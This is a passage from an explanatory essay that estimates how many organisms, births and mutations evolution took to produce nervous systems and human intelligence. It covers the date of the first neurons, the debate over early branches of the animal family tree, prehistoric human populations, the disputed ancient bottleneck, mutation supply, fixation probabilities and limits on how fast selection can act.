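Neurons rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists mostly rely on indirect evidence. The oldest fossils with visible traces of a nervous system are early arthropods from southern China, about 520 million years old. Some of the best indirect evidence is older and comes from trails that animals left as they crawled over the seabed about 550 to 560 million years ago. Crawling takes muscles and some means of coordinating them, so nervous systems were in place by about 550 million years ago. They could be much older, because the first animals to have them may have been small and soft.

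Molecular clocks give older dates. Biologists count the genetic differences between living species, use dated fossils to estimate how fast such differences build up, and calculate when their common ancestor lived. For all living animals, these estimates commonly fall between about 650 and 830 million years ago. The range is wide because the rate of change varies between lineages and because reliable fossils for calibrating the method are scarce from that period.

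The date for neurons also depends on which branch of the animal family tree split off first. The two candidates are sponges, which have no neurons, and comb jellies, gelatinous sea animals that have a nerve net. If sponges split off first, neurons could have evolved once, in the ancestor of the remaining animals. If comb jellies did, neurons may have evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in the line that led to jellyfish, insects and people. Or the common ancestor of all living animals may have had neurons that sponges later lost, which would make nervous systems as old as that ancestor.

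In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues reported strong evidence that comb jellies split from the other animals before sponges did. They compared which genes sit together on the same chromosomes in several animals and in their single-celled relatives. In some cases comb jellies had kept the same arrangement as the single-celled species, while sponges and other animals shared a newer one in which groups of genes had merged and mixed. Mixed genes are very unlikely to separate back into their old groups, so the simplest explanation is that comb jellies branched off before the mixing happened.

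In the same year, Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that neurons in the nerve net of a young comb jelly are fused into one continuous network. In most other animals, neurons are separate cells that pass signals across small gaps. This difference is consistent with a separate origin of neurons in comb jellies but doesn't prove it, since comb jellies have had more than 500 million years to modify whatever they inherited.

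Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Their analysis used gene sequences rather than the positions of genes on chromosomes, and it put sponges at the root of the family tree. Sequence comparisons have switched between the two answers for more than fifteen years, because the branches split close together in time and comb jelly genes have changed unusually fast. The chromosome evidence avoids part of this problem but depends on a small number of rearrangements, so neither answer is secure yet.

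The dispute over dates changes the count by less than a factor of two. With the nematode population and birth rate used above, a start 550 million years ago gives 2.4 × 10^30 births, and a start a billion years ago gives 4.4 × 10^30. Including or excluding nematodes changes the total a thousand times as much. A second origin of neurons would be relevant to how hard nervous systems are to evolve, but it would add almost nothing to the number of animals.

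### Whether past populations resembled today's

All of these products rest on the assumption that past populations were as large as today's. Some researchers state this assumption explicitly. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, a speculative paper, holds the mass of living things constant at 140 billion tonnes of carbon for 3.5 billion years, on the grounds that this is the simplest estimate of how much life Earth can support.

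For the earliest period, the assumption is almost certainly wrong. The BioNumbers entry *Productivity of the biosphere before it was powered by the sun* puts production at least 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower than today. Later microbes used sunlight, but production may have stayed low for a long time. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles* cites upper estimates of 170 to 500 trillion moles a year for marine production before about 540 million years ago. If each mole is a mole of carbon, that is 2 to 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 1 to 3 percent of what land and sea together produce now. The same paper suggests that microbial mats covering a twentieth of the land could have contributed up to a tenth of global production.

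The amount of life did not grow steadily either. According to Stanford University's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction*, ancient minerals record an enormous drop in the amount of life about 2.05 billion years ago, possibly because oxygen levels fell. Estimates are also less reliable for earlier periods because the chemical and fossil records become sparser and harder to interpret, as *The chitin raft hypothesis for the colonization of the open ocean* notes.

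However poor these records are, they can lower the total by less than a factor of ten. If we count only the last 540 million years, at the modern rate of cell production, we still get 9 × 10^38 cells, which is seven or eight times less than the constant-population figure. That figure could be far too low only if past oceans and soils were much more productive than today's for hundreds of millions of years, and the 2023 range allows for little of that.

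The nematode figure has a similar weakness. It assumes that modern soils existed 600 million years ago, before there were land plants to help form them. If soil nematodes reached their present numbers only 400 million years ago, the total falls from 2.6 × 10^30 to 1.8 × 10^30, not counting any that lived in the sea before then. Projecting today's populations back is a tolerable shortcut for a forecaster who works in orders of magnitude.

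### The whole biosphere or one line of descent

The totals so far include every organism of a given kind, although very few of them belonged to species in the human line of descent. Human ancestors split from those of nematodes and insects more than 500 million years ago, so humans could not inherit any improvement that later arose in a beetle's brain.

Counting only our own line of descent gives a much smaller number. Yampolskiy quotes Livnat and Papadimitriou's estimate of about 10^12 generations between the first life and the present, which means that most of our ancestors lived for about a day. Livnat and Papadimitriou remark that this is not a huge number, since a mobile phone's processor performs more steps in an hour.

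But a generation is a much larger unit than a processor step, because selection acted on a whole population in each one. The number of births in our line is therefore the number of generations multiplied by the births in each. Suppose that since the first nervous systems, our ancestral species had a trillion members on average, each with ten offspring a year. This is very generous, given how few people lived before agriculture. Even so, the total is 6 × 10^21 births, about 400 million times smaller than the figure for nematodes.

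An engineer who wanted to repeat evolution would need to know both the number of generations and the number of births. The number of generations sets a minimum running time, because each generation builds on the survivors of the last. If a computer could get through a generation in a millisecond, 10^12 generations would take 32 years, and the 600 million annual generations since the first nervous systems would take a week. The number of births determines the total work, and a computer with enough processors can do each generation's share in parallel.

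Counting only our own line could make an upper bound on that work too low. We know which line led to human intelligence only in hindsight. An engineer who started the process again would not know which population to keep, and might have to run many that led nowhere. Other species also shaped the selection pressures on our ancestors, as predators, prey, parasites and competitors, and a simulation would need something in their place.

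The narrower count can also be defended, because most organisms were never close to developing human-level intelligence. A nematode with 300 neurons hardly counts as a failed attempt at it. An engineer could also test candidates directly for intelligence and drop unpromising populations early, which natural selection could not do. A compromise would be to count all the lineages that evolved fairly large and flexible brains, such as mammals, birds and octopuses. This would exclude nearly all the animals in the table, but it would require deciding how large and flexible a brain must be to count.

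The line of descent is also hard to trace in the earliest period. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, and the cells of all animals contain mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. Our ancestry before the first animals therefore runs through several branches of life, and useful variants could arise in one branch and end up in another. The boundary of our lineage is much clearer for the period since nervous systems appeared. For that period, choosing between the whole biosphere and our lineage changes the estimate by at least eight orders of magnitude. The choice depends on whether the engineer is allowed to know in advance which animals will succeed.

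## Population sizes in the human line

About 8 billion people are alive today, but the population was far smaller for almost all of human evolution. The human line split from the chimpanzee line roughly six million years ago, and farming, which made large populations possible, is only about 10,000 years old. Applying today's population to the whole six million years would count thousands of times too many births. Shulman and Bostrom cite no source for their limit of 10^7 humans before agriculture, but researchers can check it against archaeologists' estimates of how many foragers the land supported and against the traces that population size leaves in genomes.

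### Head counts before farming

Archaeologists estimate prehistoric populations by multiplying a density by an area, much as biologists do for insects. Most of the densities come from peoples who still lived by hunting and gathering when outsiders first described them.

In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey published a series of estimates of past human populations. For one million years ago he assumed 0.00425 people per square kilometre over an area about the size of Africa, which gives 125,000 people. For later dates he raised both the density and the area, reaching one million people 300,000 years ago, 3.3 million 25,000 years ago and 5.3 million 10,000 years ago. For the last figure he assumed 0.04 people per square kilometre on nearly all land outside Antarctica. In *Demographic Archaeology* (1981), Fekri Hassan examined more closely how much food each environment offered and estimated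 that between six and nine million people were alive around the end of the last ice age. Both sets of estimates stay below 10^7, but both rely on data from recent foragers, many of whom lived on land that farmers did not want.

Newer studies let the density vary with the environment. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* predicts density between 560,000 and 360,000 years ago from plant growth, using data on recent hunter-gatherers. It then uses ancient climates and the locations of 68 archaeological finds to map where people could have lived. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* estimates that the climate could have supported about 117,500 people in Europe 21,000 years ago, with a range of 28,300 to 625,000, and 213,900 people 8,000 years ago. All these figures assume that people occupied every suitable area.

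Estimates based on the number of archaeological sites tend to be lower. *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian*, a study of some of the first modern humans in Europe, gives 0.059 to 0.254 people per 100 square kilometres. A climate-based model of a slightly later period gives 4.4, at least 17 times as high. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* uses 0.2 for European hunter-gatherers, which is within the site-based range.

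*Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* poses the biggest challenge to the 10^7 limit. Its model puts the maximum population of Sahul, the ice-age continent that joined Australia to New Guinea, at 6.3 to 6.5 million, more than Deevey's figure for the entire world. If every continent had been as densely populated, the world would have held tens of millions of foragers. However, the Sahul figure depends on an assumed curve linking plant growth to population density, and the researchers had no direct data to confirm the curve's shape.

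A world population of one to ten million is therefore a reasonable estimate for the last 50,000 years before farming, though it could have been several times larger. For most of the time before that, 100,000 to one million is a better guess. Chimpanzees, whose way of life may resemble that of the earliest members of the human line, number roughly 170,000 to 300,000 today.

### People ever born

The most widely quoted total for human births is 117 billion since 190,000 BCE, from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*. The Bureau's demographers chose a population for each of several dates, assumed steady growth between them, and applied a birth rate of 80 per 1,000 people a year up to 1 CE and lower rates afterwards. They put the population at two million in 50,000 BCE and five million in 8000 BCE. They estimate 9.0 billion births before 8000 BCE, so by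 their figures 7.7 percent of all people were born before agriculture.

That share is too low on the Bureau's own assumptions. A population that grows steadily from two million to five million over 42,000 years averages about 3.3 million, and at 80 births per 1,000 it produces 11 billion births. The table lists only 1.1 billion, the figure one gets by starting with two people in 50,000 BCE, as an older edition did. That edition's total was 108 billion. Kaneda and Haub (2021) explain that their revision added about 8 billion births for 190,000 to 50,000 BCE, but they seem to have left the next period's births unchanged. Correcting that entry gives about 19 billion births before farming, or 15 percent of a total of 127 billion.

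The birth rate is also doubtful. In a population of constant size, the yearly birth rate is one divided by life expectancy at birth, so 80 births per 1,000 implies a life expectancy of 12.5 years. Anthropologists studying recent foragers usually find life expectancies between the low twenties and the high thirties, which imply about 27 to 48 births per 1,000. At 40 per 1,000, the 19 billion would fall by half. All these totals start with *Homo sapiens*, so they leave out most of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

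### Effective population size

Genetic evidence reaches further back, but it measures effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would show the same genetic drift as the real one. Drift is the change in how common a variant is caused by chance differences in who leaves offspring. The idealised population has a constant size and random mating, and every member is equally likely to become a parent.

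Suppose such a population has N members. Each person carries two copies of every stretch of DNA, so there are 2N copies in all, and any two have a 1/(2N) chance of coming from the same copy one generation earlier. Their common ancestor therefore lies 2N generations back on average. If each letter of DNA mutates with probability μ per generation, the fraction of letters at which the two copies differ is about 4Nμ, because mutations accumulate on both lines of descent. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) uses a value of 0.0008 for this fraction in humans and 1.25 × 10^−8 for μ in its simulations. Dividing 0.0008 by 4μ gives an effective size of 16,000.

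Today's 8 billion people have about as much genetic diversity as an ideal population of 16,000. One reason is that periods of low population weigh most heavily in the long-term average. A population of 100,000 that falls to 1,000 in one generation out of every ten has an effective size of only about 9,200. Children and old people also add to the head count without breeding, and some adults have many more children than others. The head count can easily be ten times the effective size, but the ratio is not fixed.

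In 2011 Heng Li and Richard Durbin showed how to trace effective size through time with a single genome. The two copies of the genome that a person inherits differ more in stretches whose common ancestor is older. If many stretches have common ancestors in the same period, the population was small then. Li and Durbin found that the effective size of the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians fell roughly tenfold within the last 150,000 years, while African populations declined less.

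*Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* applied the method to 14 genomes. In all four groups it studied, effective size declined between two million and 500,000 years ago and recovered by 200,000 years ago. It then fell to 74 percent of its earlier peak in the Khoisan of southern Africa, and to 8 or 9 percent in Europeans and Asians.

Estimates for still earlier periods disagree. Chad Huff and colleagues (2010) studied the DNA around mobile elements, sequences that copy themselves into new places in the genome. Such insertions are rare, so DNA near one that only some people carry tends to have an unusually old history. They estimated an effective size of 18,500 before 1.2 million years ago and ruled out anything above 26,000. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* proposed 100,000 until about 980,000 years ago and 10,000 after that. In a population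 with a constant effective size of 10,000, almost every gene should trace back to a common ancestor within the last two million years, but 19 percent of the genes examined had older common ancestors.

Both estimates assume that human ancestors formed one randomly mixing population. Cousins and colleagues explain that any history in which a single population grows and shrinks produces the same distribution of common-ancestor ages as some other history in which populations of constant size separate and merge. To tell the two apart, they looked at how these ages change from one stretch of DNA to the next. In the best-fitting history, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing about 80 percent of modern ancestry. When they simulated genomes with this history and applied Li and Durbin's method, they got nearly the same rises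 and falls in effective size as in real genomes. Some of the changes inferred from real genomes may therefore reflect separation rather than a change in numbers. An effective size between 10^4 and 10^5 is still consistent with most of the evidence for the last two million years.

### The disputed bottleneck

Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported a far lower figure in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023). From the genomes of 3,154 living people, they estimated that human ancestors had only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The researchers put the loss at 98.7 percent of the population, according to Taub (2024) in *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*

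The team's method, FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants appear in one sampled genome copy, how many in two, and so on. Population history affects these counts, because a long bottleneck removes many variants and changes how common the others are. FitCoal looks for the history whose expected counts best match the observed ones.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, objected that the bottleneck had appeared in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from the most closely related African groups less than 100,000 years ago, so a bottleneck 900,000 years ago should appear in both. Deng and colleagues then showed that a history with only a mild decline produces almost the same tally as the severe bottleneck. They simulated genomes with this mild history and tested three methods on them. Two methods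 that use more information from the genome roughly recovered the true history. FitCoal produced a sharp bottleneck, even though the researchers had given it the exact expected tally, without sampling noise.

Cousins and Durvasula (2025) reported in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* that the bottleneck model fits the data worse than a single-population model without one. The geneticist Aylwyn Scally told Taub that present-day genetic differences reveal little about the period before about 200,000 years ago, because most lines of descent, traced backward, have merged by then.

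The original team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) describes their main tests. The team ran ten billion simulations to establish what the tally should be, and compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their mild history. FitCoal matched the simulated tally in 194 of 215 categories and came close in the rest, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude. Only FitCoal recovered the bottleneck in simulated data that contained one. The team also reported no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for African and non-African populations.

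The last result, if it holds, answers the objection about African populations. But the tests with simulated bottlenecks only show that FitCoal can detect a bottleneck when there was one, and Deng and colleagues had shown that it can also infer bottlenecks that never happened. Calculating the tally more accurately cannot fix that problem if two very different histories lead to nearly the same tally.

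Zhou and colleagues also cite a gap in the African fossil record, a sharp change in climate and a later increase in brain size as evidence. The fossil gap is weak evidence. *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary published with the original study, notes that human fossils and tools from this period are sparse anyway. The severe bottleneck remains possible but poorly supported.

Even if the proposed bottleneck happened, there were more than 1,280 people, the geneticist Aaron Ragsdale said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*. He added that shorter crashes could make a population look small over a much longer time. The dispute hardly affects a count of births, because the bottleneck would have lasted 117,000 years, or 2 percent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. The total would fall by only about 2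 percent even if nobody had been born during it.

### Births since the split from chimpanzees

The number of births in the human line is calculated by the same multiplication as for nematodes and insects. The period is six million years, or about 240,000 generations of 25 years. Given Deevey's series and the effective population sizes estimated from genomes, 10^5 and 10^6 are reasonable low and high values for the average standing population. The table uses birth rates of 40 per 1,000 people a year, which fits recent foragers, and 80 per 1,000, the Population Reference Bureau's figure.

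| Average number alive | Births at 40 per 1,000 a year | Births at 80 per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 2.4 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^10 |
| 10^6 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 4.8 × 10^11 |

The total is therefore on the order of 10^10 to 10^11 births. The total for soil nematodes is about 10^19 times the higher of the two totals at the forager rate. By the Bureau's figures, another 108 billion people have been born since 8000 BCE, so the last 10,000 years may have added as many births as the previous six million years.

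### Faster adaptation in larger populations

If the number of births limits how fast a species can adapt, human evolution should have sped up as the population grew. In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), John Hawks and colleagues argued that it did. They searched a survey of 3.9 million genetic variants for long, unbroken blocks of DNA around individual variants. The reshuffling of DNA in each generation gradually breaks up such blocks, so a common variant that still sits in a long block probably spread quickly because selection favoured it.

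Hawks and colleagues found too many recent adaptive changes for the rate to have been constant. If the recent rate had applied throughout human evolution, humans and chimpanzees would differ by an implausibly large number of adaptive changes, and people today would have less than a tenth of the genetic diversity they do. They concluded that adaptation had accelerated greatly in the last 40,000 years. Larger populations produce more new mutations, including helpful ones, and farming and other cultural changes created new selection pressures.

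Their method detects recent selection much more easily than old selection, because old blocks have already broken up. Their argument about diversity does not require finding the old cases, but it does require that selection produced the blocks they found. In 2011 Ryan Hernandez and colleagues examined 179 genomes and concluded that few variants had swept rapidly from rare to universal in the last 250,000 years.

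Ancient DNA allows a more direct test because it shows how common a variant was at different times. In 2015, Iain Mathieson and colleagues found strong evidence of selection in 12 regions of the genome, using DNA from 230 ancient Eurasians. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari and colleagues used DNA from more than 8,000 ancient people from Europe and western Asia and reported 347 such regions. Many of the clearest cases affect immunity, diet or skin colour. Akbari and colleagues also reported an increase in variants linked to higher cognitive test scores today, but those links come from modern societies with schools, and it is unclear what selection acted on in the past.

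Recent selection was therefore common, as Hawks and colleagues had thought. The ancient DNA in the preprint covers only about 14,000 years, so it cannot show whether adaptation was slower before then. Most of the human brain's growth took place while there were few people, and the brain has not grown as the population increased a thousandfold.

### What so small a number supports

One reading is that human intelligence was easy to reach from an ape brain. At the mutation rate above, 2.4 × 10^10 to 2.4 × 10^11 births are enough for any given letter of the genome to mutate 600 to 6,000 times, but far too few for two particular mutations to both arise in the same birth. Selection therefore had to work mostly with changes that were useful one at a time, or that had already spread by chance. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's idea of a smooth path of small improvements, at least for the last part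 of it.

The other great apes are evidence against the view that human-level intelligence evolved very easily from an ape ancestor. The ancestors of chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans had the same amount of time and broadly similar numbers, and none of them developed it. They may have lived where a bigger brain was not a net advantage, or the human line may have been lucky. The birth count cannot rule out luck, although Shulman and Bostrom think the timing of evolution suggests that the last six million years contained at most one extremely unlikely step. Shulman also raises the possibility in his slides that the luck came much earlier and gave the common ancestor of animals such as octopuses, crows and people a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. In that case, the step from ape to human intelligence could have been easy on Earth even though few planets ever get that far.

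Culture offers another explanation. People learn from one another, so a useful discovery can spread without genetic change and later generations can improve on it. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, and much better on tests of social skills, including learning from others. This suggests that much of the later gap between people and apes depends on what children learn. If so, counting births leaves out much of the search behind human abilities, because each person could try many ideas in a lifetime and pass on the ones that worked.

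Culture cannot be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not grow up to think like people. Brain volume also roughly tripled after the human and chimpanzee lines split, which required genetic change. Culture may have helped drive that change by giving better learners an advantage. If so, the same few births would have produced more progress towards intelligence than in a species without culture.

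An engineer who already had a system comparable to an ape's brain, and a setting where it could learn from others, could use 10^11 births as a rough guide to how much evolutionary search remained.

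## How many real trials the organisms amount to

Many births introduce no new heritable variant. Others repeat a variant that has already failed, or carry a useful one that is lost by chance before it can spread. The 10^11 births in the human line and the 7 × 10^39 cells that prokaryotes have produced therefore can't be used directly as counts of selection trials. To convert them, a forecaster needs the mutation rate, the chance that a good variant survives, and some idea of how much a larger population speeds up adaptation.

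### Mutation supply

A human child has about 70 single-letter changes in its DNA that neither parent inherited. The human genome is about 3 × 10^9 letters long, and each letter can change into any of the other three, so there are 9 × 10^9 possible changes. At 70 per birth, each change turns up once on average in about 1.3 × 10^8 births, which is close to the number of children born in the world each year.

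Even if all the changes were equally likely, about 37 percent would not yet have occurred after 1.3 × 10^8 births, and covering 99 percent would take nearly five times as many births. In fact, some kinds of mutation are more than ten times as common as others.

The mutation rate alone gives almost the same answer. If each letter mutates with probability μ per generation and a newborn carries c copies of the genome, each single-letter change appears once in about 3/(cμ) births. Genome length doesn't matter, because a longer genome has more possible changes but also more mutations. For humans, c is 2 and μ is about 1.25 × 10^−8, which gives 1.2 × 10^8 births.

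The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has one copy of its genome, which is 4.6 million letters long. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, use a typical mutation rate of 5 × 10^−10 per letter. At that rate, it takes 6 × 10^9 births to try each single-letter change once. That is fifty times as many births as in humans, but a few millilitres of dense culture contain that many cells.

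At these rates, only about one bacterial division in 430 produces any new mutation, so the 7 × 10^39 prokaryotic births yield about 1.6 × 10^37 new variants if *E. coli* is typical. A human birth adds about 70 new mutations, but most fall in parts of the genome where they make no detectable difference. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites an estimate that less than 15 percent of the human genome is under detectable selection, which leaves at most ten or so relevant mutations per child. Selection also acts on these together, because the child survives or dies as a whole.

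The number of births needed grows very quickly with the number of particular changes an improvement requires at once. If each change appears once in 1.2 × 10^8 births, two particular changes appear together once in about (1.2 × 10^8)^2, or 1.4 × 10^16, births.

| Particular changes needed in the same birth | Human births needed | *E. coli* births needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^9 |
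| Two | 1.4 × 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^19 |
| Three | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| Four | 2 × 10^32 | 1.3 × 10^39 |

The human line has had 2.4 × 10^10 to 2.4 × 10^11 births, which is too few by a factor of more than 50,000 to expect one particular pair of genetic changes to occur together even once. Even if every prokaryote that ever lived had been an *E. coli* cell, a given set of four changes would have occurred together only about five times, and a given set of five would almost certainly never have occurred.

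Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe made a similar but seemingly far more generous calculation in their 1998 census. They assumed 4 × 10^−7 mutations per gene per division and estimated that four simultaneous mutations would occur in every gene shared by the heterotrophic bacteria of the upper ocean once every 0.4 hours. The interval was 3.4 hours for soil prokaryotes and 170 hours for those in domestic animals. Five simultaneous mutations in every gene shared by all these populations would take 60 years.

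The two results are compatible because Whitman and colleagues counted a mutation anywhere in a gene, which is about a thousand letters long, whereas the table counts only particular changes to particular letters. Their method also raises the mutation rate per gene to the fourth power, which strictly gives the chance that four specified genes each mutate once. Four mutations in the same gene are 24 times rarer, so the wait in the upper ocean would be about ten hours. Neither correction changes their conclusion that prokaryotes can produce combinations that are out of reach for animals, but most random sets of four mutations in a gene damage it.

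Evolution rarely needs simultaneous changes if each step is useful by itself. Once the first change has spread through the whole population, the second can occur in anyone. Two useful changes in humans then take about 2.4 × 10^8 births to appear, which is the sum of the two waits rather than their product. A path of small improvements therefore shortens the search far more than a larger population does.

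### Losing good variants by chance

A useful mutation starts out in one individual, who may die young or happen to pass on the other copy of the gene. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, worked out in 1927 how often such a variant survives. Suppose each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, with an average of 1 + s, where s is the variant's advantage. Let p be the chance that the descendants of one copy never die out. For offspring numbers that follow the usual Poisson distribution, extinction has probability

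1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

and for small s the solution is p ≈ 2s. A variant that raises the number of surviving offspring by one percent therefore has about a two percent chance of fixation, meaning that it spreads to the whole population. It typically has to arise 50 times before it succeeds.

Repeats of the same mutation are therefore less redundant than they look. In humans, a particular mutation appears 50 times in about 6 × 10^9 births, so the human line had enough births for it to succeed between 4 and 40 times. If the mutation gives an advantage of 0.1 percent, the range falls to between 0.4 and 4.

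Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes an idealised population. If some individuals leave far more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to the variant, its chance of fixation is closer to 2s × Ne/N, where N is the head count and Ne the effective population size. With a head count ten times the effective size, the expected number of successes is ten times lower, or 0.04 to 0.4 for the variant with a 0.1 percent advantage. The correction is smaller if the low effective size comes mainly from a few past crashes. Human evolution could not have depended on many particular mutations of such small benefit, so it would have had to draw on traits that many different mutations could improve.

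In a species whose members carry two copies of each gene, a variant with no effect still has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to every member. A beneficial variant's chance, 2s × Ne/N, is the same when its advantage s is 1/(4Ne). Below roughly that value, selection does little to help a good variant or remove a bad one. The biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. It lies at an advantage of about 1 in 40,000 for an effective size of 10^4, and about 1 in 4 million for 10^6. Selection can therefore refine a trait further in species with large effective sizes than in humans.

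The barrier applies to each variant separately, so a trait that depends on many variants can still evolve. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals in which, at each of 1,000 places in the genome, one of two variants had a one percent advantage. That advantage was below the barrier for so small a population, so the better variant at any single place was only moderately more common than expected by chance. But the total number of better variants per individual rose far above the range likely without selection. Many genetic studies find that complex traits depend on large numbers of variants with small effects, so selection may often work this way.

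### Why a million times more animals is not a million times more search

Genetic diversity suggests that effective size does not rise in step with head count, so insects may have less of an advantage over large mammals than their numbers imply. As in the human calculation, diversity should be about 4Nμ, and mutation rates in animals vary only about tenfold, between 10^−9 and 10^−8. If effective size did rise in step with head count, the most abundant animals would therefore be vastly more diverse than the rarest. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out in 1974 that they are not, a mismatch biologists call Lewontin's paradox.

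Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, measured the mismatch between the two in 172 animal species. He estimated each species' population by multiplying the area of its range by a population density inferred from its body size. These estimates are crude, and the one for the Eurasian lynx is about a hundred times too high. But they span twelve orders of magnitude, so errors of that size could not obscure a strong relationship. Diversity spans only three orders of magnitude, from 0.01 to 10 percent. After Buffalo corrected for the resemblance between related species, a tenfold larger population was associated with only about 7 to 29 percent more diversity.

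*Previously unmeasured genetic diversity explains part of Lewontin's paradox* (2024), for example, gives the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* a population of more than 10^14 and a genetic diversity of about one percent. At the mutation rates above, that diversity implies an effective size of between 2.5 × 10^5 and 2.5 × 10^6, so the actual population is at least 40 million times larger. The flies outnumber prehistoric human foragers by at least 10^8 to one, but their effective size is only about 15 to 150 times the human one.

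Biologists do not agree on why large populations have less genetic diversity than their numbers could support. Populations may crash too often for diversity to build up. In many marine animals, a few lucky parents produce most of the next generation, and Buffalo cites ratios of effective size to head count from one in a hundred down to one in a million. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a 2024 review of the role of selection in molecular evolution, adds the possibility that species with large effective sizes have lower mutation rates.

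Selection can also reduce diversity, because a variant that spreads carries neighbouring stretches of DNA with it and replaces the alternatives. Buffalo tested this explanation by modelling every species with the strong selection that other researchers had inferred for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. For species with 10^4 to 10^7 members, the model still predicted much more diversity than they have. Making selection ten times stronger did not correct the shape of the predicted relationship between population size and diversity, and it pushed the prediction for the most abundant species well below their real diversity. Buffalo concludes that current models of this process cannot resolve the paradox.

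Effective sizes should not replace head counts everywhere, however. Genetic diversity reflects a population's long history and is strongly affected by rare crashes, while the number of new mutations in a year depends on how many animals are born that year. In 2010 Talia Karasov, Philipp Messer and Dmitri Petrov studied a gene that protects *Drosophila melanogaster* against common insecticides. Resistant versions, some with several changes, had arisen repeatedly within single populations since spraying began. For this to happen so quickly, the effective size relevant to recent adaptation must have been at least a hundred times the one that biologists infer from diversity.

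A forecaster therefore needs both the head count and the long-term effective population size. The head count is a fair guide to how often variants with a large benefit have a chance to evolve, because they can spread between population crashes. Slight improvements take thousands of generations to spread, so the long-term effective size determines whether selection can favour them at all. If brains improved mainly through slight refinements, most of the numerical advantage of insects and nematodes over mammals disappears.

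### Competition among beneficial mutations

In a small population, one useful mutation usually spreads or dies out before the next appears, so doubling the population doubles the rate of adaptation. In a large population, several useful mutations spread at once in different individuals. If the organisms reproduce without sex, two of these mutations can end up in the same descendant only if one arises again in a line that already carries the other. The line with the best combination replaces the others, and their useful mutations are lost.

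Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher worked out the consequences in 2007 for a model in which every useful mutation has the same advantage s. Useful mutations arise at a rate U per individual per generation. In small populations, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to N × U × s^2. In large ones, it rises at approximately

v ≈ s^2 × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]^2

where ln is the natural logarithm. Population size now appears only inside a logarithm. With s at one percent and U at 10^−5, a population of 10^12 adapts about 3.4 times as fast as a population of 10^6, although it is a million times larger.

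The smaller population needs 3.4 times as many generations to make the same progress, but about 300,000 times fewer births. If evolution worked with asexual populations of 10^12, counting its births would overstate the search an engineer would need to repeat by that factor. The reduction would not apply to rare combinations of mutations, which might never occur in the smaller population.

Experiments with bacteria show the same pattern. Arjan de Visser and colleagues reported in 1999 that increasing the supply of mutations in *E. coli* brought diminishing returns, as one would expect if useful mutations interfered with each other.

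Most animals reproduce sexually, which weakens the effect. Parents with different useful mutations can have a child with both, so fewer good mutations are lost because they arose in the wrong company. But genes that sit close together on a chromosome usually travel together, and selection at one still interferes with selection at the other. In 2012 Daniel Weissman and Nick Barton estimated how much this slows adaptation. Let Λ0 be the number of useful mutations that would become fixed per generation without interference, and R the length of the genetic map in morgans, a unit that measures how much reshuffling takes place along the chromosomes. The actual rate is about

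Λ = Λ0 / (1 + 2Λ0/R)

When Λ0 is much smaller than R, adaptation speeds up almost in proportion to the supply of useful mutations, and therefore to population size. When Λ0 is much larger than R, the rate levels off near R/2 and then rises only very slowly. The human genetic map is about 35 morgans long, so interference would become severe only as the rate approached 17 fixed mutations per generation. Over 240,000 generations, that rate would produce about four million useful changes, far more than anyone has proposed for human evolution. A shortage of useful mutations therefore probably limited adaptation in the human line more than competition between them did.

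### Speed limits on selection

Population geneticists have also tried to bound the search by its output, the amount of useful change selection can make to a genome in one generation. These bounds matter to forecasters because they show whether the number of generations or the number of births limited the search.

Haldane proposed the first well-known limit in 1957. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die or fail to breed. If the new variant has frequency p and advantage s, this removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population in each generation. In the simplest case, the losses from the starting frequency p0 to complete replacement total about ln(1/p0) times the population size. The advantage s cancels out because weaker selection removes fewer individuals per generation but takes longer. Haldane allowed for variants that show their effect only in individuals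 with two copies, and took 30 times the population size as a typical total. If a species can withstand losing a tenth of its members this way in each generation, it can complete one replacement every 300 generations. The human line would have had time for about 800 replacements.

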